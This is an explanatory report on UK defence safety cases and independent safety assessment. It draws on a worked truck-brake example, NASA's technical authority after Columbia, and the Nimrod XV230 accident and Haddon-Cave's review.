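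The command summary tells commanders, who do not need the full report, how to use the system safely and what could happen outside its normal limits. For the truck, it should give the maximum load and the likely effects of exceeding it, since a commander may have to choose between overloading a truck and leaving people behind. The summary should also list every assumption in the safety case. The contractor has to update the summary whenever it reissues the safety case report.

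### Aircraft have one safety case

Military aviation uses the same standard but names the documents differently. Each air system has a single air system safety case, and the contractors' arguments about the airframe, engines and other equipment are called "safety assessments". For an aircraft, a contractor delivers a safety assessment report instead of the safety case report it would deliver for a truck.

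The contract terms reflect who owns the air system safety case, which belongs first to the programme's senior official and then to the operating duty holder. A contractor's assessment is only evidence within that case. Only an aviation duty holder, or an Accountable Manager (Military Flying) where a civilian organisation operates the aircraft, can accept the risks as tolerable and as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

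With a single safety case, one person has to consider how a tired crew, a worn part and a difficult mission might combine, and reconcile assessments from companies that worked under different contracts and may have made different assumptions. For other equipment, the Ministry of Defence recommends a single safety case where possible but allows several, because a very large one can be too hard to understand.

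### Government roles since September 2026

The Ministry of Defence (MOD) revised its safety policies on 1 September 2026 to fit a wider reorganisation. Its *Defence Safety Function Operating Model* (2026) divides the ministry into four areas: the central department, the armed forces, the National Armaments Director's group, and the nuclear enterprise. The head of each area is accountable for managing the safety risks of its activities.

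For certain high-risk activities, the MOD also appoints executive, senior, operating and delivery duty holders. The delivery duty holder supervises the activity day to day, and the operating duty holder provides senior oversight. An executive duty holder has that status only for a specified activity, and the MOD warns against using the title for senior leaders in general. A contract that refers only to "the duty holder" may therefore leave it unclear which person and which activity it means.

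Under the 2026 equipment policy, the safety case is owned by either the user or the senior responsible owner, who is the official accountable for delivering the programme, and industry supports them. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Acquisition Safety Policy* (2024), accountability generally passes to the user when the system enters service, and the two must consult each other if it is unclear which of them is accountable. The ministry's 2024 procedure for project teams differs slightly from the 2026 policy, because it gives ultimate ownership of the case to a project member with delegated responsibility for safety. Both keep ownership in government, but the contractor could still receive instructions from the project member, the senior responsible owner and the future user. The safety management plan should name the owner at each stage and specify when ownership changes.

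Under the 2026 model, if a contractor's poor performance creates a material risk to personnel, the MOD must treat the matter as a safety risk when it decides on escalation and funding. Officials who cannot reduce the risk enough within their own budgets must refer it upwards without delaying to look for money locally. This should make it harder to leave a dangerous defect unresolved during a long commercial dispute.

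### A worked example: the assumptions behind an accident rate

A contractor's claimed accident rate can be correct for the use it assumed and badly wrong for the use that follows. Suppose the MOD buys 200 trucks and sets a target of no more than 0.01 fatal accidents a year across the fleet from brake failure. The contractor estimates that a truck's main brake circuit fails once in 10,000 driving hours. A warning lamp then tells the driver to stop using the back-up circuit, which works only for a short time. The contractor assumes that 1% of drivers miss the lamp, and that one in ten of those who miss it has a fatal accident. The rate per driving hour is:

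1/10,000 × 1/100 × 1/10 = 1/10,000,000

The contractor also assumes that each truck runs for 300 hours a year, or 60,000 hours for the fleet. This gives 0.006 fatal accidents a year, well below the target.

After delivery, the army drives each truck for 900 hours a year. Much of this driving is at night, when the crews wear night-vision goggles, and 10% of drivers miss the lamp. The table shows the effect of each change over a 25-year life.

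| Case | Hours per truck each year | Drivers who miss the lamp | Fatal accidents per driving hour | Fatal accidents per fleet year | Fatal accidents in 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contractor's assumptions | 300 | 1% | 1 in 10 million | 0.006 | 0.15 |
| More driving | 900 | 1% | 1 in 10 million | 0.018 | 0.45 |
| More missed warnings | 300 | 10% | 1 in 1 million | 0.06 | 1.5 |
| Both changes | 900 | 10% | 1 in 1 million | 0.18 | 4.5 |

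The expected number of fatal accidents has risen thirtyfold, although the brakes fail exactly as often per hour as the contractor predicted. The extra driving alone breaks the yearly target but leaves the hourly rate unchanged, so compliance checks would have missed its effect if the Ministry of Defence had set only an hourly target, which it allows.

The changes also affect the ALARP judgement. Suppose fitting a buzzer to every truck would cost £1 million and halve the number of missed warnings. On the contractor's assumptions, it would prevent 0.075 fatal accidents over the fleet's life, at about £13 million per accident prevented. With both changes, it would prevent 2.25, at about £440,000 each. An accountable person might reasonably reject the buzzer in the first case, but would find that very hard in the second.

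The army should have noticed the change in hours, because it had the mileage records and decided how much to drive. Under the 2026 policy, the user has to review the safety case at least every two years, and should check whether its assumptions still hold. The contractor shares the responsibility if it has a support contract that includes monitoring, since it then has to compare recorded use with the safety case. Without such a contract, it may never see the records. If the 300-hour figure came from the contractor rather than the MOD's requirements, the contractor should also have raised it with the MOD before relying on it, and the safety committee should have questioned it.

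The missed warnings are mainly the contractor's responsibility if the Ministry of Defence (MOD) told it to expect night driving with goggles. The contractor designed the lamp, and the standard requires it to consider human factors and provide evidence that each safety measure works. A trial with drivers wearing goggles could have exposed the problem. The contractor could not simply blame inattentive drivers, because the MOD regards operator error and inattention as reasonably foreseeable, and designers have to allow for them. If the MOD left night driving out of its requirements, the procurement team and the army's representatives on the safety committee should have caught the omission. If the contractor's scope had covered only the brake hardware, the official who set that scope would have had to make someone else responsible for the driver's response.

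The assumptions "300 hours a year" and "the driver sees the lamp" should both appear in the safety case report and the command summary. Without them, a commander who reads "one fatal accident in 10 million hours" cannot tell whether the unit is operating outside the assumptions behind that figure.

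## Appointing an independent assessor

The truck contractor assumed that 1% of drivers would miss the brake warning lamp, and an official reading its report would have had little reason to doubt the figure. A government can appoint an independent assessor to question such figures, but an assessor that only rereads the contractor's calculation will probably accept the 1% as well. Officials have to decide who appoints and pays the assessor, whether it audits procedures or repeats the analysis, what data it may see, who receives its findings and whether it can block acceptance.

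### The auditor's job and powers

A British defence contract can involve two auditors with similar titles. The contractor appoints a contractor safety auditor to check that the company is following its safety management plan. This auditor may come from outside the company but must be independent of the areas under audit. The Ministry of Defence (MOD) appoints the independent safety auditor, who under the MOD's standard can also ask whether the plan was adequate. If the truck company never planned a trial with drivers in night-vision goggles, the contractor safety auditor could truthfully report full compliance, while the independent safety auditor could object that the trial was missing.

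The standard does not require the MOD to appoint an independent auditor, and the MOD's procedure for project teams calls for independent review only "where necessary". The standard is also not meant for the auditor's own contract, so officials have to write the terms of that contract separately.

The ISA Working Group, a joint group of British engineering and computing societies, revised its *Code of Practice for Independent Safety Assessors (ISAs)* (2012) after comparing it with Haddon-Cave's report on the Nimrod. An assessor working to the code judges whether the safety requirements suit the planned use and whether the system meets them. The assessor should balance direct evidence, such as tests and analyses of the product, with indirect evidence about how the company worked.

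According to the ISA Working Group's *What is Independent Safety Assurance*, assessors are likely to combine audits of procedures, reviews of project documents and their own analyses. Only the assessors' own analyses give the buyer technical evidence that the contractor did not supply. They also take the most time and skill, so an official who wants them should specify and pay for them.

The independent auditor has a right to "reasonable access" to the information set, but restrictions such as export controls can prevent it. The contractor must then tell the MOD as early as possible, and the parties often solve the problem with a non-disclosure agreement. The ISA Working Group's *Guidance on the Procurement of Independent Safety Assessors* (2015) advises buyers to arrange access to third parties' data while they are hiring the assessor. If the assessor later finds that a valve maker will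 not release its test results, the buyer may no longer be able to insist on their release.

Under the code, findings typically go to the "Design or Safety Authority". In a defence contract the design authority is often the contractor, so the auditor's contract should also require it to report directly to the accountable official. The contractor must correct any "agreed" failings and settle the remedy with the MOD through the safety committee, so a finding that nobody else accepts does not oblige it to act. If others reject the assessor's judgement, the assessor must do its best to tell the people responsible for safety, and may need to warn their employer or a regulator. Neither the code nor the audit clauses of the standard give the assessor a veto.

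### Organisational, financial and technical independence

An assessor has organisational independence if it does not answer to the people whose work it judges. This is the easiest kind of independence to check, because reporting lines appear on an organisation chart. Under the ISA Working Group's code, the assessor can be an independent person, department or organisation, and more critical systems usually require more separation. The assessor should justify its independence in writing and report any conflict that arises later.

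Financial independence means the assessor's income does not depend on pleasing those people. The ISA Working Group tells buyers not to make payment conditional on the client accepting the assessor's conclusions, and not to penalise an assessor for taking a concern to senior managers. These rules remove the most direct pressure, but a consultancy that hopes to win the next contract from the same project team still has a reason to be agreeable. A buyer can reduce that pressure by having another part of the ministry choose and pay the assessor.

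Technical independence is the ability to reach a conclusion without relying on the other party's data, models or expertise. It requires competent staff, and often test equipment and access to the product. An assessor that belongs to a separate company and is paid from a separate budget still has no technical independence if everything it knows about the system came from the contractor.

### What the Columbia board recommended

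For decades, NASA had safety offices but did not give them enough money or analytical capacity of their own. On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. Insulating foam from the fuel tank had struck the wing during launch. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers estimated the damage with a model called Crater, although the foam was 400 times larger than the objects the model was designed for. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), safety staff provided no additional oversight of this analysis and were largely silent in the meetings about the strike.

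The board traced that silence partly to the way NASA paid for safety work. After the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, a presidential commission called for a safety office independent of NASA's programmes. NASA created one at headquarters, but the programmes and space centres still funded safety work across the agency. Congress's auditors warned about this in 1990, but NASA did not centralise the funding. By 2003 a programme's budget affected how much safety work it could buy from a centre, and the safety experts' livelihoods depended on the programmes they oversaw. One manager at the Johnson Space Center served both the shuttle programme and headquarters, and was expected to assess his own activities independently.

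The safety offices also could not do their own detailed analyses. Their staff could either approve the programme's engineering without scrutiny or argue in committee against people who almost always had more information. Separate funding alone would not have solved this.

The board therefore recommended an independent technical engineering authority for the shuttle, funded directly by headquarters and with no responsibility for cost or schedule. It would set technical standards, run its own hazard analyses, decide what counted as an anomaly and verify that each shuttle was ready for launch. Only this authority could waive a technical standard. Warwick, an aviation journalist, quoted board member Stephen Turcotte as saying, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." NASA's list of critical items included 4,222 component failures that would destroy the shuttle and kill its crew.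 NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of them and had left more than a third of those waivers unreviewed for ten years.

This authority would have had far more power than a British safety auditor. The year before the accident, a task force had proposed that an independent safety body hold one of three "keys" to each launch, with NASA and the operating contractor holding the others. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought the scheme imperfect but agreed that an independent safety function should be able to stop launch preparations. A veto makes an objection hard to ignore, but the accountable official may be tempted to treat the absence of a veto as proof of safety. Under a milder rule, the official could not accept the system until the assessor had reported and the official had answered each objection in writing.

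The board's models included SUBSAFE, the Navy's submarine programme, and the Aerospace Corporation, a non-profit organisation that checks launches for the US Air Force. The corporation follows a launch from the design requirements to a post-flight review. Before the launch, it sends the Air Force a formal letter stating that it has independently verified the vehicle as ready. It had about 2,200 technical staff and its own laboratories, so it could test a contractor's claims itself. The board reported a failure probability of 2.9% for launches the corporation verified, against 14.6% in the commercial sector. Those figures came from an Aerospace Corporation briefing, and independent checking may explain only part of the gap, because the two groups may also have differed in their rockets and budgets.

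### What NASA did

NASA hired Walter Cantrell, a retired rear admiral, to help establish and lead its technical authority from June 2004, SpaceNews reported. The chief engineer held the authority and delegated it to named engineers called warrant holders. Some were responsible for a system, such as the shuttle's propulsion, and others for an engineering discipline. A headquarters fund paid for their work, and they did not report to programme managers. They had the same authority as a programme manager on questions of human safety, and either could take a disagreement to headquarters.

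Government Executive's *Risky Business* (2005) described the warrant holders at work before the next launch. Wayne Hale, who chaired the shuttle's mission management team, praised their "serious independent engineering evaluation", while others complained privately about how long it took. The complaints are weak evidence in the warrant holders' favour, since a review that accepted everything would have caused few.

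The task group that monitored NASA's recovery judged that the agency had met the intent of the board's management recommendations, according to its report on SpaceRef. Seven of the 26 members were less satisfied. *NASA Return to Flight Task Group Final Report* (Crippen, Daniel and colleagues, 2005) warned that judging the recommendations one at a time could give a misleading impression of accomplishment. The seven blamed poor leadership for persistent cultural problems and a loss of engineering rigour, according to *Task group panelists blast space shuttle management* (Harwood, 2005). In their view, a separately funded authority had not changed how the rest of the agency worked.

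The original arrangement did not last long. In early 2006 a new administrator, Michael Griffin, began moving technical authority from the warrant holders to the engineering departments at NASA's centres and the chief engineers of individual projects. Programme managers still could not change the technical requirements for safe operation, and they still reported to the administrator through a separate chain of command from the engineers. The new system relied on established departments with many engineers rather than on selected individuals and their networks. No further shuttle crew died before the fleet retired in 2011. But NASA had also changed the hardware and begun inspecting the heat shield in orbit, so the record cannot show how much either form of technical authority contributed.

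### Why a second opinion on the same data adds little

Safety engineers sometimes support one claim with two separate lines of argument, called legs. *On the use of diverse arguments to increase confidence in dependability claims* (Bloomfield and Littlewood, 2004) describes several ways of doing this. One is to give the same evidence to two teams of experts who do not communicate. The second team may catch a mistake in the first team's reasoning, but wrong evidence can mislead both.

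They used probability to estimate how much a second leg helps. Suppose a test gives 90% confidence that a system is safe enough if the test's assumptions are true, and there is a 10% chance that they are false. If the engineer cautiously treats the claim as false whenever the assumptions are false, confidence falls to 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%.

Now add a second leg of the same strength. Let *r* be the probability that both sets of assumptions are false. On the cautious view that two sound legs are no better than one, the remaining doubt is:

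0.1 × (1 − *r*) + *r*

If the assumptions fail independently, *r* is 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01, and confidence rises to 89.1%. If *r* is 0.05, confidence rises only to 85.5%. If the two sets of assumptions always fail together, *r* is 0.1 and confidence stays at 81%, however carefully the second team works. If an assessor recalculates the truck's accident rate using the contractor's 1% figure for drivers who miss the lamp, an error in that figure will undermine both calculations.

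A different kind of evidence can help much more. Bloomfield and Littlewood also combined the test with a mathematical proof that the software contained no faults, again with a 10% chance that the proof's assumptions were false. The proof alone gave 90% confidence, and the two together gave 98.1% if their assumptions failed independently. They doubted that this independence would be common in practice. If engineers misunderstood how people use the system when they designed the tests, they may have made the same mistake in the specification behind the proof.

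Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, examined that connection in a more detailed model. In one example, testing and formal verification each left 12% doubt alone, and 4.5% together. The benefit of combining them shrank as errors in the specification became more likely to coincide with errors in judging the test results. In an extreme case, a successful verification reduced confidence from 99.96% to 96.7%. The model cautiously assumed that a faulty specification would let the system pass, so the success made a faulty specification seem more likely. Littlewood and Wright did not claim that real experts would face this problem, but their example is a reason not to simply count favourable reports.

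### Fifty hazards and a shared blind spot

The same reasoning applies to finding hazards. If a system has 50 hazards and the contractor misses each with probability 0.2, it will miss 10 on average. An assessor with the same miss rate, whose errors are independent of the contractor's, would miss an average of 2 of those 10.

Now suppose that half the time the assessor shares the contractor's view of a hazard, perhaps because both use the same design documents. Of the 10 hazards the contractor missed, the assessor automatically misses 5. It examines the other 5 independently and misses a fifth of them, which is 1. Six hazards therefore escape both parties. If *s* is the share of the time that the assessor follows the contractor's view, the average number missed is:

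50 × 0.2 × (*s* + (1 − *s*) × 0.2)

| How often the assessor shares the contractor's view | Hazards missed by both, on average |
|---|---|
| Never | 2 |
| A quarter of the time | 4 |
| Half the time | 6 |
| Three quarters of the time | 8 |
| Always | 10 |

In every row the assessor on its own misses 10 of the 50 hazards, so a buyer could not tell from its general record of finding hazards which row applies. The buyer needs to know whether the assessor finds the hazards that contractors miss. Greater skill also has a limited effect, because if the assessor shared the contractor's view half the time and were otherwise perfect, both would still miss 5 hazards.

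Two teams that have never met can also make the same mistakes, because some hazards are hard for anyone to see. Suppose 25 of the hazards are obvious and each team misses each of the other 25 with probability 0.4. Each team still misses 10 on average, but the average number missed by both is 25 × 0.4 × 0.4, or 4, rather than 2. Even in the ideal case, where that average is 2, there is about an 87% chance that at least one hazard is missed by both teams, if misses are independent from one hazard to the next.

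These miss rates are invented. Nobody can measure them directly for a real system, because a hazard that both parties miss does not appear in either party's records until something goes wrong.

### Close access or distance

Buyers have to decide how closely the assessor should work with the contractor's engineers. An assessor who spends years with them learns how the system works but may come to share their assumptions and become reluctant to embarrass them. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board worried that quality inspectors placed inside the shuttle's processing organisation would become too "familiar" with the work they oversaw. An assessor who keeps more distance avoids this risk but may miss problems an insider would recognise, or lose technical arguments with the engineers.

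The calculation gives some support to choosing an assessor who is distant from the contractor. An outsider who missed half of all hazards, but for reasons unrelated to the contractor's, would leave 5 undiscovered, slightly fewer than the 6 left by the more knowledgeable assessor who shares the contractor's view half the time. But an outsider who missed 70% would leave 7. An outsider who works only from the contractor's documents may know little about the system and still have the contractor's blind spots.

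One reply to the objection is that an assessor can have close access to a project without losing independence. The ISA Working Group encourages an open working relationship, in which the assessor may attend safety meetings, and prefers to keep the same assessor throughout if possible. It protects independence through the assessor's payment terms and right to raise concerns with senior managers. Its code also limits the advice an assessor may give. The assessor can explain a standard or describe good practice, but risks its independence if it recommends a particular design or safety measure, because it may later have to judge its own idea. The Aerospace Corporation's close involvement from design to launch suggests that an assessor can combine access with independence.

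These rules guard against conflicts of loyalty and financial pressure better than against shared assumptions. An honest assessor with secure funding can still adopt the contractor's assumptions about how soldiers will use a truck. To reduce this risk, the buyer could have the assessor write its own list of hazards before reading the contractor's, and speak to drivers and mechanics without the contractor present. On a long project, a second assessor could join for a few weeks to look for anything the first had stopped noticing, although the newcomer would need time to learn the design.

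Few buyers can afford an organisation like the Aerospace Corporation. An official with a small budget could have the assessor review the contractor's whole case lightly and spend most of the money testing the few assumptions that most affect the result. For the truck, that would mean paying for the night trial with goggles.

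## Checking the contractor's analysis: the Nimrod aircraft

A ministry can pay a contractor to write a safety case, assign officials to check it and hire an outside adviser, and still approve a case that none of the checkers has read carefully. This happened with the Nimrod, a maritime reconnaissance aircraft that the Royal Air Force (RAF) had flown since 1969. On 2 September 2006, Nimrod XV230 caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation lawyer, investigated the accident and concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that a competent safety case would have prevented it.

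### How fuel reached a hot pipe

The Nimrod's makers created the danger in three steps over twenty years. In about 1969 Hawker Siddeley fitted a cross-feed duct, a pipe that carried hot air from one engine to another. According to the Society of Petroleum Engineers (SPE), this let crews shut engines down in flight and restart them. The pipe could reach about 400 degrees and ran close to fuel pipes through the bottom of the No. 7 tank dry bay, a compartment where leaking fuel could collect.

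In about 1979 British Aerospace installed an extra air-conditioning unit that drew air from the duct, so the duct now carried hot air throughout a flight and not only while an engine was starting. In about 1989 the company permanently fitted air-to-air refuelling equipment. If a fuel tank overflowed during refuelling, a valve just ahead of the dry bay released the surplus, which could run back along the outside of the fuselage and seep in again through joints and seals. BAE Systems, the successor to both companies, was therefore examining its predecessors' designs when it worked on the safety case.

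XV230 refuelled in the air on its last flight. Eleven minutes later, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, the crew had warnings of a fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor. Within a minute the fire had breached the pressurised hull. The crew put on oxygen masks, turned towards Kandahar and began to descend. Their last radio contact came five minutes after the first warning, and shortly afterwards the pilot of a Harrier flying above them reported that the Nimrod had exploded. The crew had no way to fight the fire because that part of the aircraft was inaccessible and had no automatic fire suppression.

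Enemy forces nearby cut short the investigation at the crash site, and most of the wreckage later disappeared. An RAF board of inquiry had to rely on photographs and recovered recording equipment. Haddon-Cave accepted its main findings and had no doubt that the hot duct ignited the fuel. He thought the fuel most likely came from an overflow during refuelling, and next most likely from a leaking coupling, a joint between two fuel pipes.

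If he was right about the overflow, nothing on the aircraft had broken. The Military Aviation Authority points out that the valve and the duct both worked as designed, and that the RAF had maintained and flown the aircraft correctly. Because the danger was in the design, someone had to find it by analysis rather than by inspecting the aircraft for faulty parts.

### The work from 2001 to 2005

The safety case was the RAF's best chance to do that analysis. The work ran from April 2001 to March 2005 and cost over £400,000, according to Pennington's *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems carried out the first two phases and the MOD's Nimrod project team carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

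BAE had to identify the hazards, assess them and show what kept each one under control. Haddon-Cave found that BAE planned the work poorly, rushed it and cut corners. It left 40% of the hazards "open", meaning it had not shown them to be under control, and 30% "unclassified", meaning it had not rated the risk. For many of the open hazards, it only vaguely recommended further work. Hazard H73, the risk of a catastrophic fire from the cross-feed duct, was both open and unclassified.

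An unfinished analysis need not be dangerous if the customer knows what remains to be done. But according to the review's executive summary, reprinted by Parallel Project Training, BAE misled the project team and QinetiQ at handover meetings in 2004 by giving the impression that it had completed the task properly, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open and unclassified. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, a speech to nuclear engineers, Haddon-Cave (2017) recalled that the handover and signature took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

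The project team's job was to manage BAE, bring in the people who flew and maintained the aircraft, and check the reports before signing for them. Haddon-Cave wrote that the team "outsourced its thinking". It had a fairly junior person manage the task without adequate supervision. It did not read BAE's reports carefully or follow its own safety management plan, and it never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the case.

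QinetiQ should have checked that BAE had judged the risks properly and had included evidence for each safety measure. It never clarified its role, and it sent someone who was inadequately briefed to the critical handover meeting. It then signed off BAE's work without reading any of the reports. According to The Independent's *10 named and shamed over Nimrod crash*, the company's task manager either signed off the work himself or approved the sign-off. QinetiQ was independent of both the contractor and the project team, but this was of little use to the MOD because QinetiQ had formed no opinion of its own about the aircraft.

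The project team then had to deal with the hazards that BAE had left open. It rated H73 "tolerable". Even a hazard that could destroy an aircraft can get that rating if it is judged unlikely enough. According to a BBC report of the inquest, copied by a user into the forum thread *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*, a meeting in August 2004 graded an explosion in the dry bay "improbable". George Baber, who had led the project team, admitted at the inquest that the grade should have been higher. He also said that the team would not have passed the Nimrod as safe to fly if it had known then what it knew later.

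The project team had one more warning in November 2004, when a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. The duct served the air-conditioning unit and was part of the same hot-air system as the cross-feed duct. Haddon-Cave thought the rupture should have been a "wake up call", but the team completed the safety case in March 2005 with the fire hazard still rated tolerable.

### What a careful reader could have found

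The errors in the safety case were easy to spot. The Military Aviation Authority lists several about the dry bay, and someone at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's home base, could have corrected most of them.

| What the safety case contained | What the aircraft was really like | Who could have corrected it |
|---|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the area | The area had neither | Anyone who inspected the bay or its drawings |
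| The cross-feed duct was in use only during engine start | Crews used it throughout flight to supply the air conditioning | Aircrew |
| Insulation covered the hot ducts | The insulation had gaps, was in poor condition in places and was missing from some parts | Maintenance crews |
| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | Couplings leaked 30 times in 1988, and about once a fortnight by 2006 | Maintenance crews, or anyone who read the leak records |
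| No hazard from fuel released just ahead of the bay | Fuel had already escaped there during refuelling and re-entered the fuselage | Crews and engineers who knew of the earlier incidents |

The claim about a suppression system was especially harmful because a reader who believes a system will put out any fire has less reason to ask how one might start.

Simple arithmetic would have shown that the claimed leak rate was too low. Suppose, using invented figures, that the fleet flew 10,000 hours a year and each aircraft had 300 couplings. At one leak per million hours, the RAF would have expected one leak in a century. If the rate applied to each coupling separately, it would have expected three leaks a year, but a leak every fortnight makes 26. No realistic figures for a small fleet would make the claim look right. A mechanic who had spent a winter fixing leaks at Kinloss would have known from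 experience that it was wrong.

Checking whether BAE had finished would have been easier still. If 40% of the entries in a hazard list are open, the chance that ten entries picked at random are all closed is about 0.6% (0.6¹⁰). An official with no knowledge of aircraft could have picked ten entries, found about four open and asked BAE why. That would probably not have led directly to H73, but it would have shown that the work was incomplete before anyone signed for it.

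The people best placed to correct the case had little chance to see it. The RAF's operators at Kinloss did not know it existed, and only one computer terminal, at BAE's site in Chadderton, near Manchester, gave full access to it. Clive Loader, who commanded the RAF's front-line forces at the time of the board of inquiry, said that any review of the case had to involve air and ground crews, because they knew most about how the aircraft flew and had the greatest personal interest in its safety.

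### An aircraft that everyone thought was safe

Haddon-Cave traced much of this carelessness to a belief, shared by all three organisations, that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believed this would have seen the safety case as a record of what they already knew, and reading it closely would have seemed a waste of time. As with the truck's 1% figure, the three signatures rested on the same assumption, so together they gave little more assurance than one signature would have.

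A long record is some evidence of safety, but weaker evidence than people at the time supposed. Suppose catastrophic fires occur in a fleet at random, at an average rate of one every 30 years. The fleet has about a 37% chance of going 30 years without one. Even at an average of one fire every ten years, it has a 5% chance. The record also covered years when the Nimrod was newer and its use was less demanding. British Aerospace fitted the permanent refuelling equipment only in about 1989, and the RAF used the aircraft heavily over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq from the late 1990s.

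The safety record was also worse than it seemed. The crew of another Nimrod, XW666, had ditched in the sea after electrical and mechanical failures punctured a fuel tank and led to a fire they could not put out. That fire had a different cause, but it showed that a fuel fire could destroy a Nimrod in flight.

The belief that the aircraft was safe also affected how people understood the task. Haddon-Cave called the result a paperwork and "tick-box" exercise, and according to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’* he judged the Nimrod case "virtually worthless as a safety tool". He found the same habits in other military safety cases. Consultants wrote long documents about platforms they had never seen, partly to justify their invoices. They gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones and described old aircraft as designed, without considering wear. Auditors checked whether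 the writers had followed the right process, but seldom whether the argument was good.

Lord Cullen, who had led the Piper Alpha inquiry, had already heard about these problems while investigating a rail crash at Ladbroke Grove in London. A railway inspector told him that using outside consultants to produce safety cases was "completely ineffective" unless the organisation's own people took part. Another witness said that auditors followed paper trails and rarely asked whether a safety case was adequate. Cullen's reports began to appear in 2001, the year BAE started work on the Nimrod.

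### The pressure on the project team

The officials who failed to read BAE's reports were also working for a ministry under pressure to cut costs. In *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of his review, Haddon-Cave describes years of upheaval after a strategic defence review in 1998. The MOD's logistics organisation had to cut its output costs by 20% in about five years. The ministry abolished the post of Chief Engineer of the RAF, let full airworthiness audits lapse and removed a senior tier from the chain of people who delegated airworthiness authority. A former senior officer told Haddon-Cave that people who wanted to get ahead had once needed to be on top of airworthiness, but by 2004 they had to be on top of their budgets.

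Baber's team had to deliver savings while it supported operations in Afghanistan and Iraq. It also had to keep the Nimrods flying for longer than planned, because their replacement was late. Without that delay, XV230 would probably have left service before September 2006. Baber said he had at times felt "abandoned" after the MOD removed the tier of supervision above him. Haddon-Cave accepted that these pressures partly explained the team's failures, but he did not think they excused them. He also criticised two former heads of the logistics organisation. They were among the ten individuals he singled out, along with three people from BAE, three from the project team and two from QinetiQ.

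Outsourcing a safety case saves the buyer the work of writing it, but someone still has to read it, visit the equipment and argue with the contractor. A ministry that outsources the case to save money will be tempted to cut the hours needed for those checks too.

### Disputes over the cause and the dates

BAE responded to the review by saying that "the cause of the accident will never finally be determined", according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. QinetiQ said it would seek to learn from the report. BAE was right that there was doubt about where the fuel came from. The board of inquiry thought an overflow and a leaking coupling equally likely, while Haddon-Cave favoured the overflow and rejected the coroner's finding on the source as unrealistic. But the British air accident investigators and the US Air Force Safety Center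 both confirmed the board's main conclusions. Fuel from either source would have met the same hot duct in the same bay. BAE had a duty to assess that hazard whichever source was responsible, so doubt about the source does little to defend the safety case.

Haddon-Cave's claim that a proper safety case would have saved XV230 is harder to test. It assumes that, given a well-argued warning about an aircraft it badly needed, the MOD would have acted within the 18 months between the end of the work and the accident. Baber's evidence at the inquest supports the claim, although he gave it with hindsight. The coroner went further than Haddon-Cave in accusing the MOD of a "cavalier approach to safety" and recommending that it ground the fleet until certain repairs were made. Haddon-Cave thought the coroner had misunderstood the ALARP principle, and he blamed the MOD's structure, culture and procedures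 rather than indifference.

Other critics say that Haddon-Cave was wrong to date the decline of airworthiness from 1998, because it began earlier. A campaign website makes this argument in *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*. Another page on the site, *Formal notifications of systemic airworthiness failings*, alleges failings from the mid-1980s and budget cuts from 1991, and cites a 1992 report on the airworthiness of the Chinook helicopter. The site also defends officers whom Haddon-Cave blamed, and complains that they had no right of reply. Haddon-Cave did, however, interview Baber, whom he quotes.

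Haddon-Cave's own chapter provides stronger support for an earlier date. On 24 July 1998 an RAF team that had reviewed the Nimrod's airworthiness reported low manning, declining experience and too much work for too few serviceable aircraft. The team said its findings matched those of flight safety surveys from the previous two years. The strain therefore existed by about 1996, so a defence review published in 1998 cannot have started it. Officials dismissed the report at the time as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". Haddon-Cave quotes all this and argues that the later cuts made matters markedly worse, which is compatible with an earlier start. The campaigners fairly complain about where he began the story, but the evidence for a decline since the 1980s is mainly their own account.

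The earlier date would spread the blame among more senior officials, but it would not change the judgement on the safety case, because the people who wrote and checked it made their mistakes between 2001 and 2005.

Pennington thought the inquiry's conclusions, and its readiness to name people, left no doubt that it was independent. He raised the question because the inquiry had no statutory powers, sat on MOD premises and included staff on loan from the ministry.

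### What the government changed

Defence Secretary Bob Ainsworth apologised again to those affected when he presented the review to Parliament, according to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD responds to publication of Nimrod review* (2009). The Independent reported that the RAF moved two officers to posts with no safety duties. In December 2009 Ainsworth told the House of Commons how the government would carry out the recommendations. UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009) lists three main areas of change: a new military aviation authority, the management of airworthiness and the MOD's relationship with industry. The government accepted almost all of the review's 84 recommendations, according to Haddon-Cave's *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (2013).

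The most important result of Haddon-Cave's review was the Military Aviation Authority. He had found a system so complicated that nobody could easily tell who was responsible for what, and he wanted one independent body in control of it. The new authority writes the rules for every aircraft on the UK military register, whether the armed forces or a company operates it, and audits whether people follow them. It can therefore challenge a project team that is under pressure to save money, which nobody did effectively for the Nimrod between 2001 and 2005.

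Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, but he recommended that the regulator and the armed forces write them in-house, with a major role for the people who fly and maintain the aircraft. Each aircraft would have one short case, owned by the regulator. He also proposed the name "risk case", because writers who set out to prove that an aircraft is safe tend to stop looking for reasons it might not be. John McDermid and Tim Kelly of the University of York had made a similar point to him, saying that a case should argue that the risks are under control and show where they are not, since no system is absolutely safe.

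The MOD adopted only part of this. It kept the name "safety case" and still has contractors assess their own equipment. It also did not give the regulator ownership of the safety case, which would have required the regulator to judge its own work.

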